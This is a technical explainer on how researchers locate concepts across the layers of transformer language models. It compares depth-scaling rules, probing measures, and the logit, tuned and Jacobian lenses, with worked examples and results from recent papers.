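# Where concepts sit in a neural network: measured from the input, from the output, or as a share of depth

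## What it means for a concept to have a place in a network

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next piece of it. Most language models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers with the same internal design. Researchers often find that a concept, such as the sentiment of a review or the truth of a statement, shows up more clearly at some layers than at others, and they report the layer number. That number is hard to apply to another model, because models differ in depth. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) describes versions of Llama 3 with 32, 80 and 126 layers. If sentiment is clearest at layer 20 of the 32-layer model, then in the 80-layer model it might be clearest at layer 20, at layer 68 (the same distance from the last layer), or at layer 50 (the same share of the depth). Anyone who wants to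 monitor or steer a concept in a new model has to guess which of these is right or search every layer.

### From text to vectors to a prediction

A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words (a Llama 3 token covers about four characters of English on average). It looks up a vector for each token, a list of 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama 3 model and 16,384 in the largest. Every layer then computes two updates to these vectors. Its attention part moves information between token positions, and its multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately. The layer adds both to what was there before:

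vector after layer ℓ = vector after layer ℓ − 1 + attention output + MLP output

The running vector at each position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it in detail. Because layers only add, the vector at layer 30 is the original token vector plus everything that thirty layers have added. Information added at layer 5 is still there at layer 30 unless a layer in between cancels it by adding its negative. After the last layer, a final matrix, the unembedding, turns the vector into a score for every word in the vocabulary, and the model converts these scores into probabilities. Researchers can also apply the unembedding to a vector from the middle of the stack, a method called the logit lens. It is the simplest of several "lenses" that translate intermediate vectors into vocabulary scores.

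*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across different contexts, such as "a dog" or "the colour red". Researchers usually look for a concept with a linear probe. They collect texts with and without the concept, run them through the model, save the residual vectors at one layer, and train a simple classifier to predict from each vector whether the concept is present. Repeating this at every layer gives a depth curve, which plots accuracy against layer number. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) probed image classifiers and compared their probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once. In one classifier, ResNet-50, the probe's error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block, and it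 almost never rose in between.

One can also find a concept direction without training a classifier, by subtracting the average vector for texts without the concept from the average vector for texts with it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) describes two uses of such a direction, reading and steering. For reading, one takes the dot product of a new vector with the direction, and a high score means that the concept is probably present. For steering, one replaces the residual vector h with h + s‖h‖w, where w is the direction scaled to length one, ‖h‖ is the length of h and s sets the strength of the change. The rest of the model then runs on the altered vector, and its output shifts, for instance towards more positive text.

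### The rival rules

Write p for the layer where a concept sits and L for the number of layers in the model. The candidate rules are then straight lines with different constants:

p = a + bL

Under the input-anchored rule, b is 0, so p equals a and the concept sits at the same layer number in every model. We would expect this if reaching the concept takes a fixed number of consecutive steps and any extra layers come afterwards. Under the output-anchored rule, b is 1 and a is negative, so the concept stays a fixed number of layers from the last one. This would suit work that prepares the next word, which must be finished by the last layer and need not start any sooner than that requires. Under the proportional rule, a is 0 and b lies between 0 and 1, so the concept keeps its depth fraction, p divided by L. This might happen if a deeper model does the same work in smaller steps. In *Do Language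 Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) ask whether a deeper model performs new computation or "stretches out" the computation of a shallower one.

Suppose a feature sits at layer 20 of the 32-layer Llama 3 model, and someone wants to find the same feature in the 80-layer model. Input-anchoring gives layer 20. The depth fraction is 20/32, or 0.625, so the proportional rule gives layer 50. The feature is 12 layers from the end, so output-anchoring gives layer 68. The lowest and highest answers are 48 layers apart, which is more than the depth of the smaller model. For the 126-layer model, the same three rules give layers 20, 79 and 114.

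Not every feature separates the rules so well:

| Layer in the 32-layer model | Input-anchored, 80 layers | Proportional, 80 layers | Output-anchored, 80 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 50 |
| 20 | 20 | 50 | 68 |
| 30 | 30 | 75 | 78 |

Let d be the concept's depth as a fraction of the smaller model's layers, and let the larger model have D more layers. The proportional prediction is then dD layers above the input-anchored one and (1 − d)D layers below the output-anchored one. The input- and output-anchored predictions are always D layers apart. The first gap is close to zero for concepts near the input, and the second is close to zero for concepts near the output. A concept at layer 2 of one model and layer 3 of another is therefore poor evidence against the proportional rule, and so is a concept two or three layers from the end. Testing the proportional rule against both alternatives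 requires concepts in the middle of the stack.

The rules can also be combined. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted and swapped single layers in models of 12 to 48 layers. Removing the first layer was catastrophic, but removing a middle layer did little harm. They concluded that the first layer behaves like an extension of the token lookup, that the last one sharpens the final prediction, and that the kind of processing changes near the halfway point. That suggests a mixed rule in which the first few steps count from the input, the last few count from the output, and the middle steps spread over the remaining depth. If four layers at each end are fixed, layer 20 of 32 is 16 layers into a middle of 24, or two-thirds of the way. In the 80-layer model the middle has 72 layers, and two-thirds of 72, plus the four at the start, gives layer 52. Plain proportionality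 gives layer 50, so the two rules are nearly indistinguishable in mid-stack, and we could only tell them apart using features near the ends.

The mixed rule still gives a straight line for any single concept. A feature that sits a fraction f of the way through the middle has slope b = f, so the slope rises from 0 for the earliest features to 1 for the latest. A looser hypothesis drops that ordering and lets a and b vary between concepts with no common pattern. It is the hardest to refute and the least useful to someone working with a new model, since each concept would need its own measurements in several models.

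Measuring a concept's layer in one model cannot show whether the concept sits at a fixed distance from the input, a fixed distance from the output, or a fixed share of depth, because all three rules can fit a single point. Measuring ten models with 32 layers each locates the concept more firmly at that depth but doesn't show how its layer changes with depth. Measurements at two depths determine a line exactly, but any two points lie on some line, so testing whether the relationship is straight takes at least three depths. Even then, depth rarely varies alone. The three Llama 3 models also differ in width, for instance, so a shift between them need not come from the added layers.

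Researchers often assume that a concept sits at the same fraction of depth in different models. Sadeghi and Becker fixed this fraction in advance at about 0.44, which gave layer 14 in two 32-layer models and layer 21 in the 48-layer Gemma. Matching the distance from the input would have given layer 14 in Gemma, and matching the distance from the output would have given layer 30. They later swept ten depths and found that, averaged over their concepts, probes at the chosen layer came within 0.004 of the best layer's score in every model (the score is the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Layer 21 was evidently a good choice, but layers 14 and 30 may also have been good, because depth curves often have broad, flat tops. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) applies the same rule to a band of layers. Earlier work had placed the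 relevant region at 38 to 92% of the depth of another model, and the researchers converted this to layers 24 to 58 of the 63 in their own. A band that wide can include the relevant layers even if the rule is quite inaccurate.

A smaller problem is that papers count layers differently. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) lists 33 layers for the Llama 3 model that has 32 by Meta's count, presumably because it counts the initial token vectors as a layer. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) numbers layers from 0 and divides by one less than the number of layers, so the first layer has depth 0 and the last has depth 1. By that convention, layer 20 of 32 corresponds to layer 51 of 80 rather than layer 50. The difference is trivial in the middle of the network, but it can matter near the ends, where the rules being compared differ by only a few layers.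 The same paper cautions that two layers at equal normalised depth need not perform the same computation.

### Present, readable or used

"Sentiment is located at layer 20" can mean that the information is present there, that some instrument can read it there, or that the model uses it there. These meanings differ enough that two papers can report very different layers for the same concept in the same model and both be right.

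Knowing that information about a concept is present in a layer is nearly useless for locating the concept in a network. Each layer computes its output only from the previous layer's output, so it cannot add information about the input. Alain and Bengio explain this with the data processing inequality, which says that if Z depends on X only through Y, then Z holds no more information about X than Y does. Any information about sentiment in the last layer, for example, was already in the tokens. They compare a photograph of a lion with a raw dump of the image file as hexadecimal digits. The dump holds at least as much information, but a person would recognize the danger only from the photograph. In a language model, the inequality applies to all token positions taken together. A single position can still gain information from other positions through attention, so it is meaningful to say that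 a concept is "present at the last token from layer 12 onwards".

How easily an instrument can pick up the information changes with depth, so readability depends on the instrument as well as the model. A linear probe, a lens and a small neural network may each read it best at a different layer. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that a probe's score also depends on the choice of classifier and dataset, and that researchers have taken good scores to show "quality", "readability" or "extractability", often without defining these words. A good score also needs a baseline. Before Alain and Bengio trained a small digit classifier, its random layers alone reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%. One control that Belinkov reviews is to train the same probe on random labels. A probe that does well on those is memorising its examples, so its score is weak evidence about the model.

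The residual stream carries forward what earlier layers wrote, so a probe's high accuracy at a layer may only reflect information that the model encoded many layers before, as *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) notes. The point where probe accuracy rises is better evidence of where the model builds the concept than the point where accuracy is highest.

Testing whether a model uses a concept at some layer requires intervening in its computation. Barez and colleagues describe two ways to do this. Researchers can remove the probe's direction from the residual vector and see whether behaviour changes. Or they can patch, copying the relevant part of the vector from one input into the run on another and seeing whether the output changes to match. Removal is the weaker test when behaviour doesn't change, because the model may hold a second copy of the information. The best directions for probing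 and steering can differ even within a single layer. Sadeghi and Becker compared a range of directions for truthfulness and sentiment. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the directions that worked best for steering were closer to the plain difference of means than those that worked best for probing.

The gap across layers can be much larger. Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, studied where the 80-layer Llama 3.3 70B represents its conversation partner's level of expertise. The model played both sides of 28 research-planning conversations, with speakers who ranged from a high-school student to a professor and never stated their credentials. A linear probe did best at layer 8, with an accuracy of 0.79 (guessing gives 0.25), and fell to near chance by layer 40. For the causal test, they took pairs of conversations that differed in one speaker's expertise,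 added the difference in activations at a chosen layer, and measured how much of it reached the last layer, on a scale where 1 means all of it. The effect was 0.01 at layer 8, 0.86 at layer 36, and above 0.90 from layer 40.

Part of that climb is built in, because a patch at the last layer directly sets the activations being read out and must score about 1. The readout also relies on a probe, in a part of the network where the attribute is hard to decode. But comparing the final-layer activations with and without the patch, which requires no probe, put the transition in the same region, and the method does not force the effect at layer 8 to be close to zero. The separation itself is hard to explain away, though the exact layers deserve little weight because the result comes from one model and a small synthetic corpus.

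Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found that what probes could decode from a token did not always match the token's effect on the answer in vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, patching object tokens flipped the answer, although probes recovered little from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count from certain tokens, although patching those tokens no longer affected the answer.

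The layer where a concept becomes readable and the layer where the model starts using it may therefore follow different scaling rules. The larger Llama starts using partner expertise at layer 36 of 80, which is 44 layers from the end. The smaller Llama has only 32 layers, so if it uses partner expertise, it can't start at the same distance from the output.

### Onset, peak and centre of mass

Even with the instrument settled, someone has to turn a whole depth curve into one number. Here is an invented curve for a ten-layer model, with the strength of the signal above chance in arbitrary units:

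| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 0 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 10 | 3 |

The onset is the first layer where the signal passes a chosen threshold, which is layer 2 if the threshold is half the maximum. The peak, where the signal is strongest, is layer 9. The centre of mass is the average layer weighted by signal. The products of each layer number and its signal add up to 240, and dividing by the total signal of 40 gives layer 6. The concept's depth fraction is therefore 0.2, 0.9 or 0.6, depending on the measure. The centre of mass falls in the trough between the humps, where a monitor would detect almost no signal.

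*The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) finds a curve like this in the 48-layer GPT-2-XL, where the concept of credibility peaks at layer 9 and again at layer 45. When two humps are similar in height, a small change in the signal can move the highest point from one to the other. In the invented curve, raising the signal at layer 3 from 8 to 11 moves the peak from layer 9 to layer 3, but moves the centre of mass only from 6.0 to 5.8. A flat top causes a smaller version of the same problem, because chance decides which of several nearly equal layers is highest. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* therefore accepts a layer whose accuracy is within 2 to 8% of the peak.

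Onset depends on the threshold. Setting the threshold at 90% of the maximum moves the onset of the invented curve from layer 2 to layer 9. *One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026) reports onset for twelve measured curves in two ways, as the first layer to reach 95% of the peak and as the first to reach 90% of the gain over layer 0. The two agree for eight of the curves and differ by three to ten layers for the other four, with the largest difference being layer 17 against layer 27. They differ because the first threshold is measured from zero and the second from the level at layer 0, so a curve that starts high passes 95% of its peak early, before it has made most of its gain.

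The choice of summary can also affect which scaling rule appears to fit. Suppose we stretch the invented model to twenty layers, keeping the early hump at layers 2 to 4 and the late hump in the last three layers, with a signal of 1 everywhere between. The early hump stays at a fixed distance from the input, and the late hump at a fixed distance from the output. But the centre of mass is at layer 11.1, a depth fraction of 0.56 compared with 0.60 before, so a researcher who looked only at that number would report that the concept's position is roughly proportional to depth.

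A curve with no humps can also have its centre of mass near the middle. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, 2026) probed models of 6, 12 and 32 layers for relations between words, such as synonymy and antonymy. The centres of mass were all near the middle of the stack, while the peaks shifted in no consistent order. These stable centres are weak evidence for the proportional rule, because a perfectly flat curve has its centre of mass at exactly one half, whatever the concept and however deep the model. The curves here were nearly flat because Diera and Scherp weighted each layer by its raw accuracy, without subtracting the accuracy expected from guessing, and the best layer usually beat the average layer by only a few hundredths.

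## Reading intermediate layers as predictions: the logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens needs only the model itself, whereas a linear probe needs labelled examples to produce a depth curve. The blogger nostalgebraist (2020) introduced the method in *interpreting GPT*, a post on the forum LessWrong. It always tracks the prediction of the next word. Many reports that a model "settles on" an answer at some layer are based on the logit lens or a method derived from it.

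To apply the lens at some layer, one takes the residual vector h at that layer and skips all the later layers. One then applies the model's final normalisation, which rescales the vector to a standard size, multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix W, and converts the scores into probabilities. Because layers only add to the residual stream, we can write the shortcut next to what the model really computes:

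model's output scores = LayerNorm(h + everything the later layers add) × W

logit lens scores = LayerNorm(h) × W

The logit lens gives the output the full model would produce if the later layers' contributions were set to zero. After the last layer, no contributions remain to be added, so the lens's output exactly matches the model's.

In the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 layers, the early layers gave nonsense or crude guesses, but the guesses improved with depth. After "an aut", for example, an earlier layer favoured the ending "oreceptor", and later layers changed it to the correct "oregressive". By the middle layers the eventual answer had usually risen far up the ranking. But in a text that used the phrase "when people say plasma" twice, the model predicted the second "plasma" correctly, although the word ranked low at the position of that prediction until the last few layers. The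 word was available for copying all along, and it kept a strikingly high rank at the position of its first occurrence.

The post also describes a hypothetical version of GPT-2 on which the lens would fail completely. Each layer would rotate the vectors it received, and every later layer would compensate for the rotation. The computation and the output text would be the same, but multiplying the intermediate vectors by W would produce gibberish. GPT-2 evidently doesn't do this, and nostalgebraist suggested two reasons. The first is that each layer adds to the vector it receives, so it is easy to keep the same coordinates. The second is that training usually penalises the squared size of the weights, which favours spreading a change over many layers. One step of size 1 has a penalty of 1, while ten steps of size 0.1 have a total penalty of only 0.1. If the second reason is right, a deeper model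 should do the same work in smaller steps, as the proportional rule requires.

### Where the logit lens failed

How well the method works depends heavily on the model. In 2021 nostalgebraist tried it on GPT-Neo, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, and got few useful results. Keeping the model's last layer, instead of skipping it along with the other later layers, helped only partly.

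Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) documented more failures of the logit lens in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. In the GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters, the lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of 32. In BLOOM 560M and OPT 125M, two small models from 2022, the top token in more than half the layers was often the one the model had just read rather than a plausible next one.

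They also measured the logit lens's bias. For every word in the vocabulary, they averaged the lens's probability over a large body of text and compared these averages with the final layer's. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the two sets of averages differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, Pythia 160M differed from Pythia 12B, a model 75 times its size, by only 0.0068 bits.

Belrose and colleagues give two explanations. First, the later layers may add something that is far from zero on average, so setting their contribution to zero gives the unembedding a kind of vector it never receives in normal use. Second, the coordinates drift from layer to layer. In Pythia 12B, two entries of the residual vector become enormous at layer 4 and dominate any comparison between layers. With those two removed, the statistics of the vectors change smoothly with depth, and distant layers differ more than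 neighbouring ones. In many models the statistics then change sharply at the last layer, whose format the unembedding is trained to read.

### The tuned lens

Their remedy was to train a small correction for every layer:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(Ah + b)

The vector b stands in for the average of what the later layers would have added. The square matrix A re-expresses h in the coordinates of the last layer. Each layer gets its own A and b, and the model itself stays frozen. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's final distribution p and the lens's distribution q, averaged over text:

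KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)], summed over every word v in the vocabulary

This is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The lens is trained to match the model's own output rather than the word that actually comes next in the text, so learning facts about language that the model hasn't learned doesn't lower the loss. Training starts from the logit lens, with A as the identity matrix, and takes 250 steps of about 260,000 tokens each. Training a full set of lenses for one model took under an hour on one machine with eight GPUs.

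Belrose and colleagues scored both lenses by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a prediction leaves open, so lower is better. Across the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer, and its perplexity curves varied less between separately trained models. It also gave sensible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, where the logit lens had failed. Its bias was much smaller than the logit lens's.

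Changing the lens can change which inputs appear to settle early. For each question in eleven multiple-choice tasks, Belrose and colleagues recorded the layer after which Pythia 12B's top answer stopped changing. They compared this with how late in training the model had settled on its answer to the same question, expecting hard questions to settle late both in the layers and in training. With the tuned lens, the correlation was positive on every task. The logit lens gave a higher correlation on three tasks, but its correlation was −0.34 on a task about recognising duplicate questions, compared with 0.59 for the tuned lens, and −0.10 on one about whether a passage answers a question, compared with 0.41. The two lenses must have ordered the questions in those two tasks very differently, although both were applied to the same vectors.

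Because the tuned lens is trained, it could learn to make predictions from information that the model never uses. To test this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions at a given layer that most affect the tuned lens's output. They erased each direction by replacing the vector's value along it with the average over a dataset, and measured how much the lens's output changed. Then they erased the same direction inside the model, ran the remaining layers, and measured the change in the model's output. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the two effects had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model.

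They also checked whether changing a layer's vector shifted the lens's output and the model's output in the same way. In Pythia 160M, they replaced the part of the vector lying along the ten most important directions with the corresponding part from another text. The two outputs shifted more alike at later layers, and at every layer the match was somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

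These results make it unlikely that the tuned lens relies on features the model doesn't use, but they don't show that the model has already made the prediction at the layer in question. The lens may use that layer's features to compute a prediction that the model computes from the same features several layers later. Erasing one of those features would then harm both predictions. The test also doesn't check b, which is the same for every text and doesn't change when a direction is erased from h.

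### Guess, then refine

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, used the tuned lens to study at which layer the prediction settles for different kinds of words. They ran passages from English Wikipedia, cut off at random points, through GPT-2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and recorded the lens's top word at every layer.

In the first layers, the top word was usually a very common one. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top words were among the ten most frequent tokens in the corpus, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. Around 80% of these early common-word predictions had changed by the last layer. Gupta and colleagues conclude that models first make statistical guesses, because the early layers have gathered too little context to do better, and then refine them.

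They also took the token that each model finally produced and traced it back to the first layer where the lens ranked it at or near the top. Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B both have 32 layers, so we can convert their averages into both kinds of depth:

| Token the model finally produces | Model | Average layer | Depth fraction | Layers from the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner, such as "the" | Both | 5 | 0.16 | 27 |
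| Noun, verb or adjective | Both | about 20 | 0.63 | 12 |
| Fact that fits in one token | Pythia-6.9B | 15 | 0.47 | 17 |
| Fact that fits in one token | Llama 3 8B | 20 | 0.63 | 12 |
| First token of a longer fact | Both | 25 | 0.78 | 7 |
| Three-token fact, first token | Pythia-6.9B | 27 | 0.84 | 5 |
| Three-token fact, second token | Pythia-6.9B | 20 | 0.63 | 12 |
| Three-token fact, third token | Pythia-6.9B | 12 | 0.38 | 20 |

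Within one model, the settling layer ranges from 5 to 27 depending on the token. The order makes sense if harder choices need more layers. For example, "City" is easy to predict once a model has written "New York". Counting from the last time a token reached the top ranks, instead of the first, gave a similar order. The fact-recall rows cover only questions that the model answered correctly. Longer answers took more layers than one-token answers in those cases, but not when the models recalled a wrong fact.

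The table doesn't show how the settling layer scales with depth, because both models have 32 layers. Of the four models, only GPT-2-XL, with 48 layers, could be used to distinguish the three rules. Gupta and colleagues found the same ordering of easy and hard tokens there, but all three rules allow that ordering. Even exact layer numbers from one 48-layer model would do little to distinguish the rules. A feature at layer 15 of a 32-layer model would be at layer 15 of a 48-layer model if its distance from the input stayed the same, at layer 22 or 23 if its share of depth did, and at layer 31 if its distance from the output did. One-token facts settle five layers apart in two models of the same depth, which is more than half the gap between neighbouring predictions.

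The early guesses could come from the lens rather than the model. With the logit lens, Gupta and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with rare tokens dominating the early layers. They attributed this to the logit lens failing to decode those layers, since the rare group contains tens of thousands of tokens and a random readout would usually land in it. That explanation is plausible, but it means that the evidence for the guessing stage comes only from the tuned lens.

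Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, give a reason to be suspicious of the tuned lens in early layers. They compared several lenses in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In roughly the first third of the network, the trained matrix A was close to the identity, and removing b made the tuned lens's output almost the same as the logit lens's. The tuned lens predicted the model's output better in these layers, but that advantage came from b, which is the same for every text.

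A lens like that would produce frequent words as "guesses" in any model. If an early layer contains nothing that an affine map can use, the lens must give the same distribution q for every text. The q that minimises the average KL divergence is the average of the model's final distributions, which is close to plain word frequency, so the top word would always be a common one.

Gupta and colleagues ran two checks for bias, and the calculation weakens the first. They found that the tuned lens's average probability for each word matched the final layer's average, and took this as evidence that the lens doesn't inflate common words. But an uninformative lens would also learn to match those averages. For the second check, they retrained the lens while cutting the training signal for "the" by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still one of the most frequent early predictions. This is stronger evidence,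 but b shifts the whole residual vector and doesn't adjust words one at a time, so training that raises "a" and "his" may well raise "the" too.

The early readout in Pythia-6.9B can't be entirely constant, because a constant lens would give every passage the same top word, and about 10% of the early top words were outside the thousand most frequent tokens. The last token alone may explain many of these, since some words strongly suggest what follows them. Most likely, an affine map can extract little from the first few layers beyond word frequency and some hints from the last token. This doesn't show that the model itself "proposes" common words, because the later layers receive the residual vector and never the lens's translation of it.

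This affects the first row of the table most. If the lens's default output is a common function word, a passage that continues with "the" will count as settled by layer 5 even if the model has done nothing to settle it. Nouns and city names aren't default guesses, so the later rows are more reliable.

An experiment by Gupta and colleagues supports part of the refinement account without relying on a lens. They gave the models multiple-choice questions, answered with A to D, and sentiment questions, answered with "positive" or "negative". In both tasks the tuned lens showed the valid options rising to the top ranks, usually within the first half of the network, after which the models seemed to choose among them. To test this without a lens, they copied the residual vector from a sentiment question into the run on a multiple-choice question, at the same layer. The model still answered with a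 letter when they did this at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it at a late layer.

In GPT-2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 2 7B, the switch came at about the layer where the tuned lens first showed only valid options at the top. In Llama 3 8B, the lens placed the switch too late because the criterion required the exact answer words, while the model's middle layers ranked "neutral" highly on sentiment questions and sometimes favoured a lower-case version of an option letter. The patching experiment is evidence of a real change in the middle of the network, from a state that later layers can still turn into either kind of answer to a state where the kind of answer is fixed. It provides no evidence about the common words in the first few layers.

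### From a settling layer to a location

Both lenses score a layer by how closely its prediction matches the model's final output, which favours late layers by construction. At the last layer the logit lens reproduces the output exactly, so the score peaks there in a model of any depth. A researcher who compared peaks across models would therefore always conclude that concepts sit a fixed number of layers from the output, whether or not this is true.

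The onset isn't fixed in this way, but the rest of the curve also tends to slope upwards. Belrose and colleagues found that every layer's update in Pythia 6.9B pointed slightly towards a better prediction of the next word at least 95% of the time. If nearly every layer brings the vector a little closer to the output, a strict threshold on closeness will give a late onset.

The onset can also be late because the representation's coordinates change late. In a hypothetical family of models, the answer is always determined halfway through the stack, and the last four layers convert it into the coordinates that the unembedding uses. A 32-layer model determines the answer at layer 16, but the logit lens shows it only around layer 28. An 80-layer model determines it at layer 40, and the lens shows it around layer 76. The logit lens therefore makes the answer seem to form at a constant distance from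 the output, when it actually forms at a constant share of depth.

Oskin (2026) gives an example of how much the two lenses can differ in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*. He trained a 12-layer model with unusually readable components and gave it the prompt "It was the best of times, it was the", which it completed with "worst". He then used each lens to read what individual layers write to the residual stream. With layers numbered from 0, the logit lens showed the step from "best" to "worst" only at layers 9 to 11. With the tuned lens, the step appeared to begin six layers earlier, a shift of half the network's depth, with "worst" among the words that layer 3 promotes and "opposite" among those that layer 5 promotes.

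The comparison uses a single prompt and is slightly biased toward the tuned lens. Oskin read the logit lens only at the final position, but for the tuned lens he chose the most relevant position at each layer, and "worst" was the last of the five words listed for layer 3. Still, a trained lens also did better in his averages, with a decoding accuracy of 0.30 to 0.36 in the middle layers, compared with 0.05 to 0.08 for the logit lens.

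The choice of lens doesn't always matter this much. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a layer-by-layer analysis of yes/no questions gave much the same results with a tuned lens as with the logit lens. The researchers call the check exploratory because it used one random seed and only some of the layers. Comparing two fixed answer words is also easier than predicting across a whole vocabulary, because a distortion that affects both words equally cancels out.

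The tuned lens can correct for a change of coordinates, but neither lens can do much about a concept that isn't a candidate for the next word. Halfway through an angry review, the next word may well be "the", and a lens that works perfectly will then show "the", however clearly the vector also encodes the anger. The same applies to a conversation partner's unstated expertise, which Okamoto and Sarti read with a probe. From the start, nostalgebraist warned that the logit lens shows only part of what the vectors contain. *PatchLens* (2026) adds that information the model relies on later may never appear as a top-ranked token.

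Some of what a model computes may not correspond to any word. For about 35% of the feed-forward units that Oskin examined, neither lens decoded the output into anything recognisable. One group of 21 units responded to clause and sentence boundaries, and their output didn't correspond to any particular token.

Training a lens to match the output can make this problem worse. Gurnee and colleagues built six sets of prompts in which the model has to use an intermediate concept that appears in neither the question nor the answer, then checked how highly each lens ranked that concept. The tuned lens did worse than the logit lens, even though it predicted the model's output best at every depth. On two of the sets it recovered almost nothing. The next token in those prompts was a full stop or a line break, so a lens trained to predict the output would mostly show that token. Barez and colleagues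 also warn in their survey that the tuned lens may hide intermediate steps because it imitates the final answer well. Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens to try to avoid this. It measures what a vector makes the model more likely to write at any later point.

The tuned lens can still reveal an answer that the model later abandons. Belrose and colleagues showed several models a few worked examples with wrong labels, then a new question of the same kind. In BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, on a task about how the meanings of two sentences relate, the tuned lens gave better answers at an intermediate layer than at the last one, where the answers had fallen to the level of guessing. The intermediate layer was therefore more useful for a monitor, but a score based on agreement with the final output would have ranked that layer below the last one.

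When a lens shows a concept for the right texts and not for others, the vector at that layer must contain the information. The onset is therefore the latest layer at which the concept can have become readable, and a probe may well detect it earlier. How much earlier depends on when the model converts the concept into output coordinates, and that conversion may follow a different scaling rule from the concept itself.

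## The Jacobian lens in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and in models that repeat their layers

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens measures a vector's effect on later positions as well as on the next word, and they used it to divide Claude Sonnet 4.5 into three ranges of depth. Other researchers have since applied it to open-weight models, including two that run the same layers several times. In those two, the depth at which a concept seems to appear depends heavily on which later layer researchers choose as the lens's target.

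### An average of derivatives

Suppose we change the residual vector at layer ℓ and position t by a tiny amount and run the rest of the model. The last-layer vectors then change too, at position t and at every later position t′. If the original change is small enough, its effect at each position is nearly linear, and a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, describes it. Gurnee and colleagues average these matrices and use the result to translate a vector h from layer ℓ:

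J = average of ∂(last-layer vector at t′) / ∂(layer-ℓ vector at t), over prompts and over positions t and t′ ≥ t

JacobianLens(h) = LogitLens(Jh)

The average covers 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text like the model's pretraining data, and gives one matrix per layer. If J were the identity matrix, the method would be the logit lens. Unlike the tuned lens's matrix, which is trained, J is computed from the model's derivatives.

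A Jacobian from a single prompt would mix the model's general tendency to say a word with effects specific to that prompt. Averaging over prompts keeps the general tendency. In an invented example, strengthening a direction raises the score of "money" by 1 in each of two prompts, but raises the score of "river" by 2 in one prompt and lowers it by 2 in the other. The average effect is 1 for "money" and 0 for "river".

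Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, worked out what the averaged matrix approximates. Let y be the last-layer vector averaged over the present and later positions. If the vectors h followed a Gaussian distribution, J would be exactly the slope of the best linear prediction of y from h:

J = Cov(y, h) Cov(h)⁻¹

Real activations aren't Gaussian, and the layers between h and y aren't linear. Each of these departures adds an error to the lens.

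For Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues took the derivatives of the second-to-last layer because the last layer sometimes added noise. On all six of their sets of prompts with an unstated intermediate concept, the Jacobian lens ranked that concept higher than the logit and tuned lenses did, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of them. Averaging over only ten prompts was enough to beat both. Through most of the network, however, it was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next word, as one might expect, since it also counts later positions.

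The lens also gives each word a direction in the residual stream, so researchers can test whether these directions affect behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". When they swapped the "Soccer" direction for the "Rugby" direction, the model answered "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, these swaps put the new item in the model's top five answers in 88% of trials.

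The Jacobian lens has one direction per token, so it can only identify concepts that have a single-token name. A prompt injection, for example, shows up as the separate words "prompt" and "injection", and some concepts may not show up clearly at all.

### Three ranges in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Gurnee and colleagues sampled 25 evenly spaced layers and renumbered them from 0 to 100, so "layer 38" in their paper means 38% of the way through the model. In roughly the first third of the model, the lens mostly gives noise. From about 38% to 92%, it shows concepts that often appear in neither the text nor the model's next word. After that, it gives the next word.

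They call the middle range a workspace, by analogy with a theory of consciousness in which many brain processes share a limited set of contents. One example shows how the workspace's contents change with depth. They told the model to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting that "hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine" at later layers, then "seven". In the final layers it showed "edly", the piece of the word the model was about to write.

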